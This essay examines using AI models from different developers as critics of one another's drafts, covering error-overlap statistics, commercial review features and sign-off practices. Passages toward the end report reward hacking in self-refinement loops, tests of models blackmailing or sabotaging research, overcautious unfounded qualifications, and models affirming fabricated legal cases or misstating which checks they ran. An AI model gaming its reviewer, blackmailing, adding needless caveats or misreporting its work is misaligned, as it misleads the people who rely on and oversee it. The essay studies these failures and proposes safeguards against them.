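Two critics with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval for the difference: 6.7 to 22.0).

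The Claude review that found 56 errors was the best of three, and the others found 37 and 29. But a Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found more errors than two Claude reviews, whichever runs were used. The mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

GPT-5.4 may have raised the total just by being the better critic, so Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces for which he had complete results. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 points wasn't statistically significant, so most of the benefit could have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from mixing models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third critic raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

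The joint-miss formula from the previous section shows how far the two critics were from independent. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

They actually both missed 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The same calculation for Claude's two weaker reviews, which found 45 errors between them, gives about 0.54. The misses of two Claude sessions therefore seem to overlap more than those of Claude and GPT-5.4, but each correlation comes from only one pair of reviews.

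A correlation of 0.31 doesn't prove that Claude and GPT-5.4 share a blind spot, because it could arise just from some errors being harder to find than others. Difficulty clearly varied by type of error. When given the request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions, and Claude's results had a similar gap. Differences between the five types of planted error would by themselves produce a correlation of only about 0.08, but difficulty can also vary a great deal among errors of the same type.

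Planted errors may not represent the mistakes that creators make on their own. Song partly checked this using ReaLMistake, a public collection of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, most of them wrong, with several models' verdicts on each answer. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Recall and false alarms both rose for GPT-4's answers and both fell for Llama 2's. Claude 3 Opus may therefore have been stricter than GPT-4 and more lenient than Llama 2, without adding much new knowledge. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

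### A different critic or a better one

Separating difference from strength requires drafts from both models, with each model reviewing both sets. Suppose that Claude finds 40% of the faults in its own drafts and GPT finds 55%. What this means depends on how they do with GPT's drafts:

| Critic on GPT's drafts | If GPT is the better critic | If a different critic helps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude | 40% | 55% |
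| GPT | 55% | 40% |

In the middle column, GPT should review everything, including its own work. In the last column, each model should review the other's work. GPT should review Claude's drafts in both cases, so an experiment that uses only Claude's drafts can't settle the question.

GitHub's test of Rubber Duck, a reviewing agent in its command-line programming tool, has the same limitation. GPT-5.4 reviewed the plans and code of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. With these reviews, Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap to Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model working alone. On problems that involve at least three files and usually take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than without it.

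The critic found some serious faults. In one case, a new scheduler would have started and immediately exited without running any jobs. In another, a loop overwrote the same entry each time, which silently dropped three of four categories from every search. But GitHub doesn't report results for using a second Claude session as the critic. A new Sonnet session might have found these faults too, and a new Opus session might have found more. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT's sessions. Comparing scores for both pairings with scores for same-model critics would help show whether a different model makes a better critic.

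*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) comes closer to holding strength constant, though its critic was used to improve a model's instructions, not to review a deliverable. With a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama critic, the same model as the one it advised, the average score on six benchmarks was 49.4%. With a Qwen3 critic of the same size it was 46.6%, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama critic it was 39.9%. Changing the family lowered the score by about 3 points, and using a smaller critic lowered it by 9.5. Models of equal size can differ in ability, but the result is a reason not to choose a weak critic just because another company made it.

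### Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft uses cross-model review in Researcher, the agent in its Copilot assistant that searches the web and a company's files and writes reports. According to Microsoft's help page, a GPT model writes the report and Claude then reviews it. The feature, called Critique, was still limited to customers in an early-access programme when the page was written. Microsoft expects to let GPT review Claude's drafts in future, according to Reuters' *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early users*.

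In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) describes a workflow in which one model plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes the draft. A second model, Claude, checks the draft against a rubric that covers the reliability of the sources, the completeness of the report, and whether a precise citation supports every key claim. Claude then produces an improved report, so it is both critic and reviser, although Microsoft says it shouldn't become a second author. The announcement doesn't describe any further review of Claude's changes before the user receives the report.

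Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields, with a separate rubric for each task. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and the company ran every task five times. Compared with Researcher using a single model, Critique improved three of the four parts of the score by these amounts:

| Part of the score | Gain |
|---|---:|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation | +3.04 |
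| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

Citation quality, the fourth part, also improved significantly. This is encouraging because a separate reviser made citations worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Critique's gains were significant in eight of the ten fields.

TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter* reports that Critique scored 57.4% overall. That is 7.0 points above the best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity's research agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft took the competitors' scores from that paper. Those scores don't include OpenAI's research agent based on GPT-5, as The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out, or newer models such as GPT-5.4 working alone, as TechRadar notes.

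The results support Microsoft's claim that its two-model system beats its one-model system, but they don't show that the second model has to come from another developer. The published comparison doesn't include a version in which a new GPT session reviews and rewrites GPT's draft. If such a version, with the same rubric and a similar amount of extra computing, gained as much, the benefit would come from the extra pass. The comparison also doesn't include a version in which Claude does all the work, so the gains may just mean that Claude writes better reports than GPT.

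Microsoft also tested its own product. It followed the benchmark's published procedure and used the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, but a strict judge can still be biased. A GPT judge might score GPT's reports higher than versions Claude had rewritten, in which case the real gain would be larger than the reported one. But judges from different companies also tend to score the same styles highly. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after another model had changed only the style. That effect could account for some of Critique's gains in presentation, and perhaps in other parts. Blind grading by experts in each field would be more convincing.

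Researcher has another feature, Council, that uses two models without making either one a critic. GPT and Claude each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. If the reports disagreed about the registration rule, the reader would know to look it up. Agreement would be less informative, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### False findings from the critic's own ignorance

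A critic from another developer has its own gaps in knowledge. If a purchase subsidy for cargo bikes began after the critic's training data ended, the critic may report that the brief made it up. Song classified 187 of the outside critics' 1,995 false findings, or 9.4%, as errors of this kind. In 136 of them, the critic claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A program sorted the findings by keyword and nobody checked the results, so the numbers are approximate. Letting the critic search the web should prevent many of these errors.

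Severity labels are also less useful for filtering out false findings from outside critics than from Claude. The outside critics rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. Claude gave those ratings to 54.5% of its correct findings and 28.2% of its false ones. Keeping only the findings rated major or critical would raise precision from about 25% to 40% for Claude, but only from 28% to 33% for the outside critics.

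In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and code, search the web, and make up to five criticisms per paper.

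| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but more of their criticisms met all three standards, though only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. Their most common weakness was not knowing what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2, for instance, faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that the collaboration at CERN keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. The models also read poorly, reporting things as missing that were in the paper. Claude faulted an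 air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, but the paper had a calibration procedure for it. All three models were prone to both kinds of error.

### Paying for the same criticism several times

Different models also repeat one another's criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. When both reviewers were AI models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% when both were human. The scientists complained about this redundancy in 28 of the 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses.

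The sevenfold difference is partly due to review length. If two identical reviews each make five separate criticisms, there are 25 ways to pair a criticism from one with a criticism from the other, and only 5 of those pairs, or 20%, match. With nine criticisms each, only 11% match. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine, so the measure would be higher for the AI reviews even at the same level of duplication.

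The second and third AI reviewers still added some of the human reviewers' points. On average, one AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and the three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised about 61%. As with planted errors, some of the shortfall may come from points that are hard for any model to notice. Each model reviewed each paper only once, so the study can't show whether three sessions of one model would have overlapped even more.

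Outside critics also have practical drawbacks. They need access to the deliverable, which may be confidential, and an organisation has to approve another supplier. Microsoft, for example, requires a customer's administrator to allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Critique.

Changing the critic's instructions may be an easier way to find more faults than changing the model. Kim, Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark from the study, on which an AI judge scores new reviewers against the best human criticisms. When limited to five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8%, a recall of 26.6% and an F1 of 41.4%. Raising the limit to fifteen increased its precision to 95.5%, its recall to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6%. The highest-scoring of the other models, still limited to five criticisms, had an F1 of 50.9%.

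## What a passed review says about safety

GPT-5.4 raised fewer than half of the points that the best human reviewers raised. A critic like this is still useful for advice, because every real fault it finds helps and a person decides what to do with the work. A passed review from it is a weaker basis for releasing the work without further checks, because any fault it missed then reaches the client.

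Software developers already disagree about whether to rely on critics in this way. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that programming agents should replace human inspection. An agent can read the full file, tests, change history and documentation together, and it applies the same scrutiny at any hour. But a consistent critic may also miss the same kind of fault every time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) is more cautious. It measures where review agents fail to find bugs, so that developers know where they still need people.

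### What a pass means

Suppose a company produces 1,000 market briefs, and 200 of them have a serious fault. The table compares two critics that each wrongly reject 10% of the sound briefs. One catches 60% of the faulty briefs, and the other catches 20%, as might happen if it were wrong about most of the same things as the creator.

| | Catches 60% | Catches 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty briefs that pass | 80 | 160 |
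| Sound briefs that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Share of passed briefs that are faulty | 10% | 18% |

Without a critic, 20% of the briefs would be faulty. The first critic halves that share and the second barely changes it, but the client sees the same "passed" label either way.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* defines a verifier's precision as the share of approved work that is right. The percentages in the last row are 100% minus that precision. A critic that rejected faulty and sound briefs equally often would leave the faulty share of approved briefs at 20%, even if it rejected most of them. To reduce that share to 1% in this example, the critic would have to catch 96% of the faulty briefs.

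How safe a passed draft is likely to be also depends on how good the creator is. If only 2% of drafts had a serious fault, the critic that catches 60% would reduce the share to 0.9%. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many drafts have a serious fault, usually by having an expert check a sample. The catch rate can vary too. For example, models approved unsafe patches more readily when the conversation presented the patches as the models' own work.

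These figures are for a single review. In a loop, the creator revises the rejected briefs and submits them again. If it fixes every serious fault and breaks nothing, about 8% of the briefs that pass either review will be faulty. If it changes only the wording, and the second review is independent of the first, the share rises to 14%, because faulty briefs get another chance to pass.

A critic can also reject a faulty brief for the wrong reason. It might reject the market brief because the price comparison is missing, then pass it once the comparison is added, without ever questioning the registration rule. Counting the first rejection as a success would overstate how well the critic catches the more serious fault.

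### Rare faults that do serious harm

Developers usually judge critics by average quality, which can improve while the worst faults remain. Suppose one brief in 1,000 contains legal advice that would expose the client to prosecution. Ten out of 10,000 briefs would contain such advice, and a critic that caught 60% of them would miss four. The share of briefs without such advice would rise from 99.90% to 99.96%. A benchmark of 100 tasks, like the one Microsoft used to test Critique, is too small to detect that change.

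It takes many checks to show that a fault is rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends backing any claim that work needs no review with about 3/*q* clean audits, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nq*)

If a fraction *q* of outputs have serious faults, the chance that *n* = 3/*q* audits all come back clean is about 5%. A developer who can accept one serious fault in 100 briefs therefore needs about 300 clean audits, and one who can accept only one in 1,000 needs about 3,000. The audits have to cover the same kind of task, so success with market briefs wouldn't justify skipping review of contracts. They also need a more reliable checker than the critic, or they will miss the same faults the critic does.

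Few companies will audit 3,000 briefs. For claims that could do serious harm, it's more practical to require a specific check every time, whatever the critic decides. In the market brief, someone would compare every legal rule with the authority's own page.

### Constitutional AI

Developers can also use critique and revision to train a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them as follows:

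1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to elicit something harmful.
2. The model criticised its answer according to a principle chosen at random.
3. It rewrote the answer in response to the criticism.
4. It repeated the criticism and rewriting, for a total of four rewrites per prompt.
5. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers.

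In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy that may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against the hacking.

In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices to score answers, then trained the assistant to produce answers that scored highly.

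The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content. Further rewrites scored better for harmlessness but worse for helpfulness. Human raters found that the model trained only on rewrites was less harmful than the original helpful model but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for harm. After the second stage of training, it was less harmful than both of the other models, and it almost never evaded a sensitive question.

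The method worked even though the critic's comments were often inaccurate or exaggerated. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism first worked about as well, but Bai and colleagues kept the criticism because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. They also found that too much training against the preference model led to stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

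Those models are four years old, but Anthropic still uses a constitution to train Claude. The old version listed separate principles, while the current one also explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers. Others have adopted the approach too. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) trained a Mistral model on answers revised in response to criticism, and *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes constitutions for national AI models that the public can help revise.

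*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how much the rewriting step contributes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma. It then reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. The researchers trained a model on this data and tested it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training on the answers without the final rewrite reduced the rate to 19%, while training on the rewritten answers reduced it to about 1%.

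This is unusually strong evidence for a revision step, but it concerns training, where one bad answer among thousands does little damage, whereas a client relies on one particular brief. The same experiments show how a good test result can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never failed it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

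### Drafts written to please the critic

A creator in a revision loop can also learn from the critic's comments what earns a higher score, even though its weights don't change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both author and judge for five rounds, using the same rubric in both roles. Human raters with a background in the humanities then scored the essays with that rubric, without seeing the earlier versions or comments.

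With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. In one published run, the judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection on leadership. The author added two sentences spelling out the essay's moral, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The author then resubmitted the essay unchanged, and the detail score fell from 9 to 7, so some of the score changes were noise.

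Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When both roles saw the same number of rounds, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length, but the sample was small, so a gap may still have existed when the contexts differed.

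The experiment used the same model as author and judge, so it can't show whether sharing a model made the problem worse. The researchers suggest that it did, because both roles would exploit the same shortcuts. However, when GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so sharing a model was not enough to cause the inflation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old.

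In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim when nothing in the material the model received supports doing so. In one test, a model reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to address its own comments. The table shows the share of the original claims that the revised paragraph retracted.

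| Model | Polishing only | One rewrite for peer review | One round of self-review and revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 7.9% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

For example, one paper described its network as more stable, and the revision stated that it was not making this claim. Over three rounds, paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length.

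Some retractions were improvements. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims in Astra's rewrites with the full papers. Astra had produced these rewrites in a single step that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that 28 of the changes were justified and 10 were unnecessary. But of 60 qualifications added by three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong.

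AI reviewers still gave higher scores to versions with the qualifications. Two models, from Anthropic and DeepSeek, scored rewrites that addressed likely concerns 0.7 to 1.3 points higher out of 10 than versions the same writers had only polished. When another model deleted only the qualifications, scores fell by an average of 0.82 points, though some of this drop may be due to lost content. Four doctoral students found Astra's longer versions harder to read and less certain in tone, but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the added caution hadn't kept them from understanding the main points.

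Redundant warnings are a safety concern because a reader may overlook an important one among them. A market brief that qualifies every figure would protect its writer from criticism, but the client wouldn't know which figure to check.

Liao and colleagues' results show that a draft can appeal to reviewers from other developers without being easier for people to read, but they didn't compare same-model with cross-model review, or shared with fresh contexts. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT models rewrote papers given the AI reviews, and GPT reviewers then raised their scores more than Claude did. This fits the idea that a shared model family makes the problem worse. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so GPT reviewers may respond more to rewriting of any kind.

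A developer can check for this problem by having a critic outside the loop score the drafts without sending comments back. If scores from the loop's critic keep rising and the outside critic's don't, the creator is probably tailoring its drafts to the loop's critic. People should also read a sample of the drafts, since AI reviewers can all score needless qualifications too highly.

### The person who signs off

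One well-documented failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over a passenger's injury on a flight. In March 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz wrote the brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

According to the judge's sanctions opinion, LoDuca read the brief for style and grammar but didn't check the cited decisions. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. The wording of his questions suggests he asked in the same conversation that had produced the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the court ordered copies, and Schwartz submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

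Current models can search the web and would be much more likely to find that the cases didn't exist. But LoDuca put his name to citations he hadn't checked because he trusted the colleague who had written the brief, and that part of the failure didn't depend on the model.

An AI review could give the person signing off on the work another reason to skip the checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In a survey reported by *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews said they highly trusted its summaries without further human checking. These are self-reports, and people might check more carefully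 when their own name is on the work.

Experiments on code review suggest that AI comments can redirect people's attention without reducing the time they spend. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code alone or with a review that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Those given a review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems but did not find a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time because they had to verify the comments. This is less encouraging than OpenAI's experiments, in which AI criticism helped people find more faults.

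Some evidence suggests that people are no less careful when they know AI was involved. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. They examined the labelled code just as closely as the rest and spent longer on it. But a label saying that AI wrote something may make people suspicious, and they may instead be reassured if the label says AI has checked it. None of these experiments measured how much people check a long report that has been marked "passed".

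What the AI shows a reviewer also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people judge whether AI-written sentences were true, with help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and supporting evidence. A manager who signs off the market brief should therefore see the authority's rule next to the brief's claim, not just a green tick.

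*Counting the Bandages* supports this advice with an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts that contained a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In the 16 reviews where they let the error through, they had never looked at such a line. Reviewers who overrated the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected 135 minutes of later repairs. These times come from values stated in a prompt, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how long people take at work.

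*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking a claim must be cheaper than accepting it uncritically, and that a named person should own the final verdict. It also warns that a human reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, or have no authority to stop the release. A short review record can help with the first of these problems. For the market brief, it might look like this:

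| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | New session of the creator's model, with web search |
| Version reviewed | Version 3; the creator changed the price table afterwards |
| Checks completed | Recalculated every total; opened six of the eight sources |
| Checks not run | Registration rule: the authority's website didn't load |
| Unresolved findings | The cited report doesn't contain the sales forecast |
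| Findings rejected by the creator | Growth rate: recalculated and found correct |
| Decision | Name of the manager, with authority to hold the brief |

The manager can see from this record that nobody has confirmed the registration rule, that the forecast has no source, and that nobody has reviewed the latest price table. Where possible, the program that runs the loop should fill in the version numbers and the list of completed checks from its own logs. Critics have described figures they never received, so their account of what they checked isn't reliable enough.
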